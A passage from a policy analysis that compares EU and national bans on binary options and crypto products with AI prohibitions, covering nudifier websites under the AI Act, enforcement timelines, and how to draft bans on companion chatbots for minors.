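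Elsewhere, platforms acted without being legally required to. Twitter banned binary options adverts in August 2017, and Facebook followed in January 2018 with a policy that also covered cryptocurrencies. Facebook called its policy "intentionally broad" and meant to work out later which advertisers were honest (Davies, 2018, *Facebook Is Banning All Ads Promoting Cryptocurrencies*). Canadian regulators had been asking social media companies for such bans since March 2017. The platforms' bans, Canada's ban, Israel's export ban and ESMA's ban all came within a year, so nobody can separate their effects.

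### App stores

In March 2017 ASIC searched the app stores and found more than 330 binary options apps whose sellers appeared to have no Australian licence. Four fifths of the apps had no risk warning, and one promised profits in as little as 60 seconds. Some related websites only collected phone numbers and other details that salespeople could use for cold calls. ASIC gave Apple and Google the list, and both companies quickly removed the apps.

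In June 2017, Apple changed its rules worldwide to exclude all apps for trading binary options, but MacRumors' *Apple removes some binary options trading apps* (2017) found at least five similar apps still on sale. Allens (2017), an Australian law firm, expected the problem to continue because Google relied on users to flag bad apps and a seller could submit another one for a small fee. *Beware of Binary Options Mobile Apps*, from the US derivatives regulator (the CFTC), also asked the public to report suspicious apps to the stores.

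Apple's rule came with a suggestion to "consider a web app instead". Sellers could keep their customers by sending them to a website, so what they mainly lost through the removals was the convenience of an icon on the phone and whatever trust people place in Apple's checks. ASIC did not estimate how many Australians the removals protected.

### Card networks and banks

When a customer pays a broker by card, the broker's bank, known as the acquirer, collects the money through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The networks set rules for acquirers and can penalise those that break them. A network can therefore use the acquirer to put pressure on a broker in Cyprus in ways a Canadian regulator could not.

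Visa began restricting cross-border sales by binary options sellers in 2016, after regulators in North America reported a surge in complaints. *Visa Tightens Screws on Binary Options, Targeting US and Canada* (Mizrahi, 2016) describes letters telling acquirers to restrict these sales and asking card issuers to report customers' disputes. Visa and Mastercard went further in 2018. They put brokers without a licence in the customer's country into a high-risk category, which at Visa also included casinos and betting shops. According to *VISA's Unregulated Brokers Crackdown to Cause Pain Offshore* (Golovtchenko, 2018), customers could then dispute a payment for up to a year and a half, and only acquirers with a special registration could serve such brokers. An acquirer that kept one as a client risked having to refund customers long after the broker had vanished. No law required these measures,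 though regulators had pressed for them.

Early results in Canada were disappointing. By September 2017 the networks were blocking sellers at regulators' request, but complaints were arriving at about the same pace as in 2016, when there were more than 800. Roy pointed out that victims usually complain six to eight months after they first pay, and that a publicity campaign had encouraged more of them to come forward. Both points are reasonable, so the 2017 figure is weak evidence for or against the blocks.

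OBSI's *Binary options are highly risky and can leave investors with no protection*, a bulletin from Canada's ombudsman for investors, is more informative about the gaps. People in Canada could still buy binary options by other means after the card networks blocked the payments. Some who had paid by card tried to reverse the charge because the seller would not let them withdraw their money. In the cases OBSI investigated, they failed because of the networks' policies, and OBSI could not tell the banks to pay because the banks had followed those policies correctly. The networks blocked new payments to these sellers before they offered much help to people who had already paid.

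Some sellers meanwhile switched to other products. One family lost $180,000 to a binary options company and then saw from its account statements that the company had taken a new name with "CFDs" in it. By early 2018 Roy was reporting that fraudsters increasingly used cryptocurrencies, according to iNFOnews.ca. FinanceFeeds' *Canada's binary options ban fails to deter fraudsters* describes others who were still selling binary options nearly seven months after Canada announced its ban, while pretending to work for properly regulated firms.

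### Websites that undress people in photos

Services that make sexual images of real people without their consent rely on the same kinds of businesses. The EU's ban on these services took effect on 2 December 2026. That morning Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, checked the ten most visited websites of this kind and found nine still open to visitors from Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The analytics company Similarweb estimated that the sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

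The testers also uploaded a photorealistic picture to ten sites, using an AI-generated person to avoid harming a real one. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress the person without asking for payment, and six produced a nude image free of charge. The main step the sites took to comply with the law seems to have been a tick-box or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent, which is unlikely to count as an adequate safeguard.

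Nobody in the picture could refuse consent, so the test can't prove that every site would have undressed a real woman who had refused. A site could in theory compare each photo with a live picture of the user to check that they show the same person. There is little reason to believe these sites do, but a regulator imposing a large fine would need proof. Mantzarlis therefore suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photos or set up legally protected tests with real pictures that people donate.

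All of this describes the first day of the ban, so it is very little evidence of whether the ban will work. The October traffic is more useful as a baseline. Sites have to follow the ban for visitors from the EU but not for most others. If EU visits fell by half over the next few months while the other 32 million or so monthly visits held steady, the ban would be the most likely explanation. Some of the measured fall would come from people in the EU using software that makes them appear to be elsewhere.

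The sites still depended on mainstream technology companies, including Google and Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects a large share of the world's websites. At least two sites sent users' photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba can't recall copies people have already downloaded, but whoever hosts the model for a website can stop hosting it. The testers also found adverts on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites.

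### The Commission's questions to Google, Apple and Meta

On the same day, the European Commission formally questioned Google (for its app store and search engine), Apple (for its app store) and Meta about undressing apps on their services. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the AI Act's ban is aimed mainly at those who make or use the systems, not at the app stores that list them. The Commission asked whether the companies had assessed the risk that their services fuel gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop people, including children, from downloading illegal apps. Such a request is not an accusation, but the answers can lead to a formal investigation.

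The choice of companies addresses only part of the problem. The Commission says that app stores are often the main way people get to these apps, but the services in the audit were websites, which people can visit without an app store. The announcement does not mention any questions to hosting companies or card networks. Nobody has compared how many images people make through apps and through websites, so it is hard to say which matters more.

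ASIC had an easier task in 2017 because it could give companies a list of 330 apps to remove, whereas a general question about risk leaves each company to decide which apps to remove. The authorities that enforce the AI Act could draw up a similar list, which would probably be a better use of their time than pursuing each seller. Köver reports that Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, which enforces the ban there, received just over 40 new staff positions for its work.

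### Earlier lawsuits

Before the ban, authorities relied mainly on lawsuits to fight these sites. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of them in August 2024 for breaking laws on deepfake pornography, child sexual abuse material and unfair competition. His office said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By mid-2025 it reported that ten had gone offline or stopped serving California, and that one operator had agreed to pay $100,000.

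That is a good result for a city government, but the customers seem to have gone to other sites. The 16 sites had about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, and the ten biggest sites had more than 38 million in October 2026. The two groups differ and the counts may not be exactly comparable, but the later figure should be lower if the lawsuit had reduced demand much.

Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 to stop it from advertising undressing apps on Meta's platforms. The company had continued to advertise them after Meta removed earlier adverts. The lawsuit targeted only that company and didn't commit Meta to catching other advertisers, and the adverts that turned up in December 2026 suggest that some still get through.

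### Blocking the wrong people

When intermediaries make mistakes, honest businesses often lose out. When Apple excluded binary options apps, established Japanese brokers lost theirs too. Nikolova's *Yahoo's YJFX, GMO Click confirm their iOS binary options apps no longer available* lists two of these brokers, which told clients to trade through a web browser instead. Facebook's broad policy shut out honest cryptocurrency businesses along with the frauds.

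Automatic filters make this worse, because most of what they check is harmless. Suppose a platform screens a million adverts, of which 1,000 are illegal, with a filter that catches 90% of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 900 illegal adverts and 9,990 legal ones, so more than nine in ten of the blocked adverts are legal. A list from a regulator that has looked at each seller avoids most of these errors but always misses the newest sellers.

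How many mistakes are tolerable depends on the harm each kind does. A photo editor wrongly removed from an app store for a week loses some sales and can come back, but a woman can't undo the spread of fake nude pictures of her through her workplace. Platforms should therefore remove suspected undressing apps more readily than a budgeting app with a doubtful advert, provided somebody reviews appeals quickly.

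### Private companies as police

Critics of these measures also object that a company such as Visa can ruin a business without a hearing. France addressed this by writing intermediaries' duty into law and having a Paris court decide on website blocks. A Japanese broker that lost its app had broken no Japanese rule and had no judge to appeal to. Secrecy also makes critics suspicious. Golovtchenko wondered whether the card networks had coordinated with Google, Facebook and the EU authorities in 2018, but admitted that he had no evidence.

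The objection is weaker where the company applies a public authority's decision. The card networks exempted brokers licensed in the customer's country, so in practice financial regulators decided which brokers could take card payments, and a broker that disagreed could take the matter up with the regulator.

Image generators have no licences, so an app store or card network has nothing comparable to check. It has to judge for itself whether a service's safeguards are good enough, which even the audit could not determine from outside. Companies in that position will probably either wait for a scandal or remove everything that looks risky. If a national authority published a decision about a particular service, app stores and card networks would have firmer grounds to act, and the service would have a decision it could appeal.

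### Sellers that return under new addresses

A blocked website can reopen under a new address within hours. France's financial regulator, the AMF, could not block sites itself and had to go to the court in Paris, which held hearings about every two months, according to FinanceFeeds' *France's AMF reports closure of 138 binary options, Forex websites*. In just over three years, the AMF got 138 addresses blocked, while its blacklist grew to 445. If a seller needs one day to open a new address and the court needs 60 days to block it, the seller can operate for 60 of every 61 days.

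Measures that are hard for the seller to undo work better. A site that moves to a new address loses its place in search results, and with it most of its traffic if people find it by searching. It may also need a new advertising account and a new bank willing to process its payments. Search engines and payment firms therefore probably matter more to the EU's ban on undressing services than hosting companies do, although Indicator's first-day check can't show which loss would hurt the sites most.

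These measures do little for people who are already customers. Binary options sellers had their customers' phone numbers and could call them with the new address. The family that lost $180,000 learned the company's new name from their account statements, because the company had kept their account.

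## Who can update a ban, and how fast

A seller can change its product or web address in a day, so a ban's effectiveness also depends on how quickly lawmakers or regulators can change its wording. ESMA could amend its ban on binary options by its own decision, but had to review the ban every three months or it would lapse. Article 5 of the AI Act has no expiry date, and changing its wording requires a new law approved by both the European Parliament and the Council.

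### ESMA's three-month bans

ESMA renewed its binary options ban and its CFD limits three times each, for three months at a time. The binary options ban ended on 1 July 2019, a year after it began. JD Supra reports that ESMA did not renew it again because most national regulators had adopted permanent measures by then.

In its first round of reviews, ESMA fixed two faults. It narrowed the binary options ban to exclude some low-risk products. It also added a shorter version of the compulsory risk warning for CFDs, because the original exceeded some advertising companies' character limits.

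Both faults were drafting problems, unrelated to changes in the market, that firms ran into as soon as they tried to comply. A three-month deadline is useful for finding such problems. ESMA's 2020 advice to the Commission describes no further changes from the second and third renewals.

The short term was a burden for both brokers and regulators. An industry association complained that brokers had to rebuild their business around rules that might disappear in three months, which made it hard to plan or set a budget. ESMA had tried to help by announcing the content of its measures on 27 March 2018, 14 weeks before the binary options ban applied and 18 weeks before the CFD limits did. For each renewal, regulators had to collect data from across the EU, analyse it and translate the decision into every EU language.

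The handover to national regulators added more work. Each authority had to notify ESMA of its own permanent version of the rules, and ESMA had to publish an opinion on it. ESMA issued 51 opinions, many on copies of its own rules. Its stakeholder group called the arrangement highly inefficient. Some national versions differ from ESMA's, so a firm that sells across borders has to check each country's rules.

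The EU has since lengthened the interval. From 1 January 2022 ESMA has had to review a measure at least every six months, and after two renewals it can renew for a year at a time. Keeping a ban in place for three years took 12 decisions under the old rules and takes five under the new ones. ESMA had asked for a way to make its measures permanent or, failing that, a term of 18 months, which would have required only two decisions in three years.

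ESMA argued that a product harmful enough to ban is unlikely to become harmless within six months. This is a good reason not to renew a ban every few months for years, but a weaker reason to skip an early review, since drafting faults show up in the first weeks. The current rules, which set three six-month terms followed by yearly ones, seem a reasonable compromise.

The renewals also produced evidence, since much of what ESMA knew about CFD clients after 2018 came from the surveys it ran for its reviews. The permanent national bans have no renewal deadline. MiFIR requires an authority to revoke a ban whose conditions no longer hold, but sets no date for checking them. ESMA's stakeholder group wanted a review every year.

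### The yearly review of Article 5

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need to change. The Commission can add a high-risk use itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. For prohibited practices, it can only report its findings and perhaps propose a law.

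The Act sets out criteria for changing the high-risk list but none for Article 5, so the European Commission worked out its own. It considers adding a practice only if both of these conditions hold:

- The practice is new or emerging, undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and falls outside the existing prohibitions.
- Other EU laws leave a gap that makes a change to the prohibitions necessary.

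One member state suggested banning AI systems made to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing EU laws, such as those on cybersecurity and attacks on computer systems, already dealt with most of that risk, so the proposal failed the second condition. The case for banning systems that generate nude deepfakes was stronger. The existing bans on manipulating and exploiting people do not cover them, because a woman whose photo somebody has altered has not been led into doing anything harmful.

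The second condition leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. Generating sexual images of children can already be a crime, so arguably no gap existed there either. The Commission answers that other laws approach a problem from different angles, with different means of enforcement, and may not deal with all of it, but the same could be said of the laws against malware.

The conditions also help to decide whether a new ban is needed, but not when an old one has stopped being useful. The Act does, however, have a test for taking a use off the high-risk list.

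The Commission published its first report on 20 May 2026. When it asked member states at a meeting whether Article 5 needed changing, most of those present saw no need, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was lack of experience, as the bans had applied for only a few months and enforcement had not begun. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to the public consultation proposed further bans. The Commission counted everyone who left that question blank as satisfied with the list, so the rest include people who may never have thought about it.

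The evidence also predated the scandal over sexualised deepfakes made with Grok. The member states met in May 2025, the consultation closed that July, and the Commission's search for AI incidents stopped at the end of May 2025. The report identified a possible gap for such images and promised further analysis, but by then Parliament had already written a ban into its negotiating position.

### How the deepfake ban became law

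The ban on non-consensual intimate images passed as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the AI Act.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the package, without a new prohibition |
| March 2026 | Parliament adds the ban to its negotiating position |
| May 2026 | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agree on a text |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves it |
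| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the law, which enters into force three days later |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

The ban on undressing apps applied just over a year after the European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The AI Act had taken more than three years from proposal to adoption. ESMA's binary options ban was faster, applying six months after ESMA got the power to impose one. But ESMA and the national regulators had worried about binary options for many years before 2018, and small undressing apps had been causing scandals for years before 2026. In both cases, most of the delay came before anyone started the formal procedure.

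Legislators were quick this time partly because of luck. They already had a bill to amend the AI Act before them when the Grok scandal broke. The bill also had a deadline, because it had to postpone the rules for high-risk systems before they took effect on 2 August 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which reproduces Parliament's announcement of the deal, quotes Parliament negotiator Michael McNamara calling the ban on these apps "a key part of the Parliament's mandate". Neither side had much reason to lose the whole package over the ban.

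The next harmful practice may appear when no suitable bill is open. The Commission would then have to write a proposal first, and in its May 2026 report it only promised more analysis.

In the European Parliament's final vote, 423 members voted for the package, 57 voted against and 174 abstained, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The vote is a poor measure of support for the ban, because members could not vote for it at that stage without also accepting the delay to the high-risk rules.

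The law gave all companies the same 131 days between its publication and the start of the ban. Some notice was fair to providers of general image generators, who had to build safeguards. It is harder to defend for apps whose only purpose is to undress people, since their providers had nothing to adapt and could have closed them.

### When authorities got their powers

The AI Act's first eight prohibitions took effect 18 months before authorities had the full enforcement powers the Act gives them.

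Sources disagree about when enforcement of the AI Act began. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* and Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* both give 2 August 2025, while the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026. The dates differ because the enforcement powers took effect in stages, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows.

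| Date | What began to apply | What it meant for the bans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions | The practices were illegal |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapters on governance and penalties | Member states had to name authorities and have rules on fines |
| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the general rules, including market surveillance | Authorities could use the Act's powers to investigate and order changes |
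| 2 December 2026 | The two newest prohibitions | Authorities could enforce them from the first day |

The rules on fines came a year before the rules on investigations. The Commission's date is more useful, because an authority can hardly fine a company fairly without the power to make it hand over documents. In the meantime, a member state might have used powers from its own national law, but in May 2026 several had still not finished naming their authorities.

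Paul, Weiss notes that during the gap, people affected by a banned practice could ask a national court for an injunction, although the Act gives them no express right to damages. This would not help employees much, since they would have to sue their own employer over software they may never have seen.

About a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. This is almost no evidence of whether companies were complying, since the authorities were not yet fully equipped to check. The lack of enforcement also slowed the yearly review. Member states told the Commission that they lacked the practical experience to judge the list, and they would not get that experience until enforcement began.

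A company that used a banned system during the gap could still be fined. The Commission's AI Office has five years from the day an infringement ends to act on the systems it supervises, so it could still fine a company that stopped using one in early 2026. The company would surely object to being punished for anything it did before the penalty rules began.

Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can now demand information, enter a company's premises in the EU and seal its records. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. For a company with 10 billion euros in annual sales, that is about 1.4 million euros a day.

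The AI Office can also end a case by making a company's own promises binding, without ruling that the company broke the law. This is quicker than a fine and may stop the harm sooner, but other companies learn less about the ban's limits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" when it supervises general-purpose models. The Office may well handle banned practices the same way, at least when the company is large and willing to talk.

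A first fine within months of August 2026 would have been unusually fast. Before ruling against a company, the AI Office has to send it preliminary findings and let it see the file. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the office may take four months to say whether it will. A request sent on the first day of enforcement could therefore have waited until 2 December for a reply.

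### Britain's ban on crypto notes

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has reversed part of a ban. In January 2021 it banned the sale to retail customers of derivatives and exchange-traded notes based on cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. An exchange-traded note is a debt security that trades on an exchange and tracks the price of something else. On 8 October 2025 the FCA lifted the ban for notes traded on exchanges it had approved, but kept it for derivatives. It said the market had evolved and the products had become more mainstream and better understood.

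The ban on the notes was weak from the start because it covered only one way to bet on crypto prices. In 2022, someone with £1,000 could lawfully buy Bitcoin instead. The price risk was the same, and the buyer also had to keep the coins safe or trust a crypto exchange to do it. Nearly all the demand for the notes could move to a lawful substitute that was about as harmful. Derivatives are different because they usually add leverage, which a person who simply buys coins doesn't have.

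The notes ban may still have protected some people. Bitcoin lost about three quarters of its value between November 2021 and the end of 2022, and a cautious saver who would buy only through an ordinary broker would have avoided that loss. By 2025 the price had more than recovered, so the same saver also missed the gains. The reversal doesn't prove that the FCA was wrong in 2021, nor would a later crash prove it wrong in 2025.

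The FCA proposed ending the ban for retail customers in June 2025, and the change took effect four months later, because a regulator that bans a product through its own rules can lift the ban by changing them. But the ban had no expiry date, and it had been in force for more than four years before that proposal. A compulsory review after 18 months would at least have made the FCA explain why the notes were banned when the coins were not.

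### Permanent, expiring or amendable

The case for a permanent ban is strongest when the harm does not depend on market conditions. The EU regards the practices in Article 5 as violations of fundamental rights by their nature, and it would be strange if employers could start reading their workers' emotions again because a ban lapsed through oversight. Sellers will also probably move on to something else if they expect a ban to last, whereas they can keep their software and customer lists and wait if they expect it to lapse in three months.

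A useless ban can survive because hardly anyone cares enough to repeal it. The US ban on onion futures has lasted 68 years without clear evidence that it steadied prices, and only Congress can end it.

When a ban expires, the regulator has to justify it again to keep it. This seems right when an unelected body takes a lawful product off the market, since the sellers have broken no rule and can't vote the regulator out. Australia's regulator did this well when it evaluated its 18-month binary options ban before extending it. But a renewal can become a formality, or can fail because the public has lost interest even though the harm continues. Each expiry date also gives the industry another chance to lobby.

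In theory, a ban that an agency can amend is the best answer to relabelling, because the agency can change the definition when a seller adds one cent to a payout to escape it. But agencies can be slow too. ESMA promised in July 2018 to watch whether firms used turbo certificates to get around its CFD limits, and Germany's restrictions on turbos took effect almost eight years later, in June 2026. Parliament and the Council dealt with undressing apps in far less time.

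The main objection to letting an agency amend a ban is that legislators should make that decision. Bans on AI systems can limit freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, and the preamble to the 2026 amendments includes a long paragraph on why the new bans' limits are justified. Breaking Article 5 can cost a company 7% of its worldwide turnover. EU law also lets Parliament and the Council delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law to the Commission. Deciding which practices to forbid seems fairly essential, so a court might strike down a power for the Commission to add entries to Article 5.

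MiFIR nevertheless lets ESMA ban a whole category of product. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a comparable ESMA power over short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price falls), partly because precise conditions limited ESMA's discretion. Legislators could therefore try giving the AI Office a similar power to ban a type of system for six months, after which the ban would lapse unless Parliament and the Council adopted it. ESMA's own request in 2020 for a legal act that would make its temporary measures permanent supports this approach.

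With such a power, the AI Office might have banned undressing apps in the spring of 2026 instead of leaving them until December. General image generators would have been much harder to ban, because the AI Office would have had no loss figures like the ones brokers gave regulators, and a hasty ban would also have affected everyone who uses them to make adverts or illustrations.

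## Drafting an AI prohibition and testing it

An agency with the power to ban AI systems would still have to write the ban, and experience with binary options helps only where an AI system resembles a financial contract. A ban on companion chatbots for minors makes a good test case. These chatbots talk with users as friends, partners or confidants, and American lawmakers have written several competing definitions of them since 2025.

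### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

The terms of a five-minute binary option specify what every buyer will get, but a general chatbot may explain fractions to a girl in the afternoon and play her boyfriend at midnight, a use its maker may never have planned. ESMA's method of listing a product's features therefore works badly for chatbots, because a list that covers the boyfriend will often cover the homework help too. The lesson about relabelling matters even more for them, since a seller can turn an assistant into a character with one paragraph of instructions to the model.

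Brokers also need a licence, so regulators could threaten them and make them report their clients' losses. A company can generally release a chatbot without anyone's approval. California's new law on companion chatbots fills part of this gap by requiring independent audits, starting by January 2029. But the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), exempts operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue until 2032, and these smaller sellers are probably the least careful.

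Payment firms could put pressure on binary options sellers because every bet moved money. Many chatbots are free to use, but someone still has to pay for the computing. If 50,000 users each chat for an hour a day and an hour costs the operator 1 cent, the operator spends $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year. That money has to come from subscribers, advertisers or investors, and regulators can put pressure on the first two sources of money through card networks and advertising platforms.

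That pressure does nothing when users run the model on their own computers. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A 16-year-old with a good gaming PC can run such a model at home with a character description copied from a forum. No company can see the conversation or switch the model off. Finance has no equivalent, because somebody always has to pay the winner of a binary option. A ban at the source, like Israel's, comes too late once people have copies.

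A ban on AI companions for minors can still reduce harm if few minors switch to models run at home. Suppose 5% of minors' companion use moved to home-run models that were three times as harmful, and the rest stopped. The remaining harm would be 15% of the original. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban on intimate deepfakes. According to its preamble, when users get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take only corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. This is fair to researchers who release models openly and can't recall a download. It also gives a company with a risky model a reason to publish the weights, since it may then have to do less.

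The benefits of companion chatbots are harder to dismiss than those of binary options. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, reports that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11% use them daily. It lists several suicides that families blame on chatbots, but also quotes research on the comfort and company users find in chatbots.

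American courts may also treat a chatbot's replies as speech. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, reminded California's governor that the state had violated the First Amendment when it tried to ban the sale of violent video games to minors. A broker could not make that argument about a CFD. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, so some rules for minors survive, but a ban that covers ordinary conversation would be much easier to attack.

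### What lawmakers have written so far

California's definition, from a 2025 law (SB 243), covers an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes customer service bots, internal productivity tools, video game characters and standalone voice devices. According to the committee's analysis, general models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can count as companions because they use emotional language and can recall earlier chats.

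In September 2026 California built on this definition with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, notes that OpenAI supported it. Most of its duties apply from July 2027. The law lets minors use companion chatbots, but by default it limits them to one hour per session and two hours a day and turns off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent certain chatbot behavior, such as simulating romantic interest in a child.

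The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would impose an outright ban. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026), and in late June it was still awaiting a full Senate vote. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both the original text and the committee's replacement. The original covered chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship or therapy. The replacement covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also does one of two things: it shows lasting affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or it has a persistent persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or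 social entity.

New York's law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a conversation and bars operators from giving minors any of 12 "unsafe" features. These include claims to be human, flattery, outputs framed as personal opinions, and use of personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier.

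The EU has no specific rule. In May 2026 the European Commission decided to monitor companions, as it did therapy chatbots.

Three invented products help compare the American texts. One is an app that sells a customisable girlfriend. Another is a general assistant that has a warm tone and remembers past chats. The third is a language app in which pupils write to "Camille", a fictional French girl who remembers their news and says she is glad to hear from them.

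| Text | Girlfriend app | General assistant | Camille | What happens to minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Covered | Covered, in the committee's view | Probably covered | Access with limits |
| GUARD Act, original | Covered | Depends on its design | Probably covered | No access |
| GUARD Act, May 2026 | Covered | Possibly covered when users confide in it | Probably covered | No access |
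| New York | Covered | Covered | Covered | Access without the 12 features |

California's definition can be broad because the consequences for a wrongly included product are modest. Camille could still write to pupils for up to an hour at a time. New York's law would require her to drop the persona of a French girl. The GUARD Act would remove her entirely, so errors in its definition do more harm, and the Senate committee was right to narrow it.

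### Banning it by name or by purpose

A drafter might begin by banning products by name: "No one may offer an AI friend, AI girlfriend or AI companion to anyone under 18." This wording leaves open all four routes around a ban. A girlfriend app can call itself an interactive story, claim to serve only adults, or move abroad, and its users can switch to a general assistant. The wording would also stop minors from being offered a harmless app called "Museum Companion" that answers questions about paintings.

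The next draft defines the banned product by its purpose: "No one may supply to anyone under 18 an AI system intended to provide friendship, romance or emotional support." Renaming the product no longer avoids the ban if the adverts still show a girlfriend. But the seller can get around it by advertising the app as creative writing practice and leaving users to explain in their videos what else it does. The general assistant stays outside the ban.

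This draft also begins to cover a chatbot that comforts bullied children and encourages them to tell a teacher. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, makes a similar objection to the GUARD Act, arguing that companions can help minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. An exemption for such tools would be easy to write, but any seller could then describe its AI girlfriend as a wellbeing coach, much as Earkick renamed its "counselor".

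A purpose test is hard to apply to a product's audience as well as to the product itself. If a seller can escape a ban by writing "adults only" in its terms, it will. CCIA read AB 1064, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2025, as going to the other extreme and treating a chatbot open to everyone as intended for children unless the developer had expressly excluded them. In both cases, a line in the terms of service could decide whether the ban applied, regardless of who actually used the product.

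### Banning it by function and safeguards

A third draft no longer depends on the seller's intention: "No one may supply to anyone under 18 an AI system that simulates a personal relationship with the user and continues it from one conversation to the next, or that foreseeably does so for lack of adequate safeguards." The second half copies the structure of the EU's ban on intimate deepfakes. The draft now covers the girlfriend app, whatever its name, and a general assistant that readily plays the same role.

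The word "adequate" is essential. According to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, AB 1064 would have banned companions for children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. If an assistant fails in one conversation out of 2,000 and minors start a million conversations a day, it will fail 500 times a day. Its maker can foresee this, so AB 1064 would have required it to exclude minors. A test of adequate safeguards lets the regulator ask instead whether careful companies do better than 1 in 2,000. In his veto message, which the California Legislature reproduces, Newsom warned that the bill might unintentionally become "a total ban" on minors' use of these products. That fear was reasonable for any chatbot that can discuss most subjects.

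Describing the function is harder than choosing the standard. In the GUARD Act's phrase "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction", "sustained" may modify only "relationship". If so, a homework assistant that responds kindly when a boy mentions that his dog has died could count as an AI companion. Requiring a relationship that continues between conversations avoids this problem.

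It also gives sellers an obvious loophole. The AI girlfriend could forget everything at midnight, after giving the user a "diary" to paste into the next day's chat. Nothing in the system would continue the relationship, but the user's experience would hardly change.

The ban also covers Camille, because she remembers her pupils and acts as their friend. Exempting fictional characters would exclude her, but it would also exclude the girlfriend. A better fix is to replace "personal relationship" with a short list of behaviours, some taken from California's law: expressing romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and asking for money to keep the relationship going. Camille does none of these things. However, the list would still allow a chatbot that acts as a lonely child's best friend without doing any of them, and some parents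 would worry about that product most.

Wider wording can also cover too much. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the GUARD Act's original definitions could cover customer service bots and search engines' summaries. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that New York's bill covered homework tools, accessibility apps and coding assistants. The enacted law exempts customer service, research and technical help, but only where the tool can't respond on other topics, which few tools built on a general model can guarantee.

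### Deciding who is a minor

Sellers can also claim that their users are adults. If a rule applies only when a company knows a user is a child, companies have an incentive not to find out. CFD firms had a similar incentive to accept clients as professionals.

New York makes the restricted version the default. An operator may provide the 12 features only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor, and a user's own statement about age counts only if the user claims to be under 18. The GUARD Act would freeze every existing companion account on the day it took effect until the user was verified as an adult, and typing in a date of birth would not be enough.

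Age checks close much of the gap but also affect adults. Suppose a service has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its check misclassifies 5% of each group. It lets through 5,000 minors and blocks 45,000 adults, or nine adults for every minor it misses. Those adults must show identification or lose access, which is a lot to ask of people who confide in the product.

A ban on features handles this better than a ban on access. New York's law lets a company avoid age checks by giving everyone the restricted version, and California allows something similar. The GUARD Act has no such option because it bars minors from the product, which a company can't do without checking everyone's age.

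The age limit is a separate dispute. CCIA (2026) wanted New York's law to protect children under 13 rather than under 18. That would leave out Adam Raine and every other teenager on the California committee's list of deaths, the youngest of whom was 13. California takes a middle course, letting parents block access entirely for under-16s, while 16- and 17-year-olds may continue saved conversations if the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.

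### Sellers abroad and app stores

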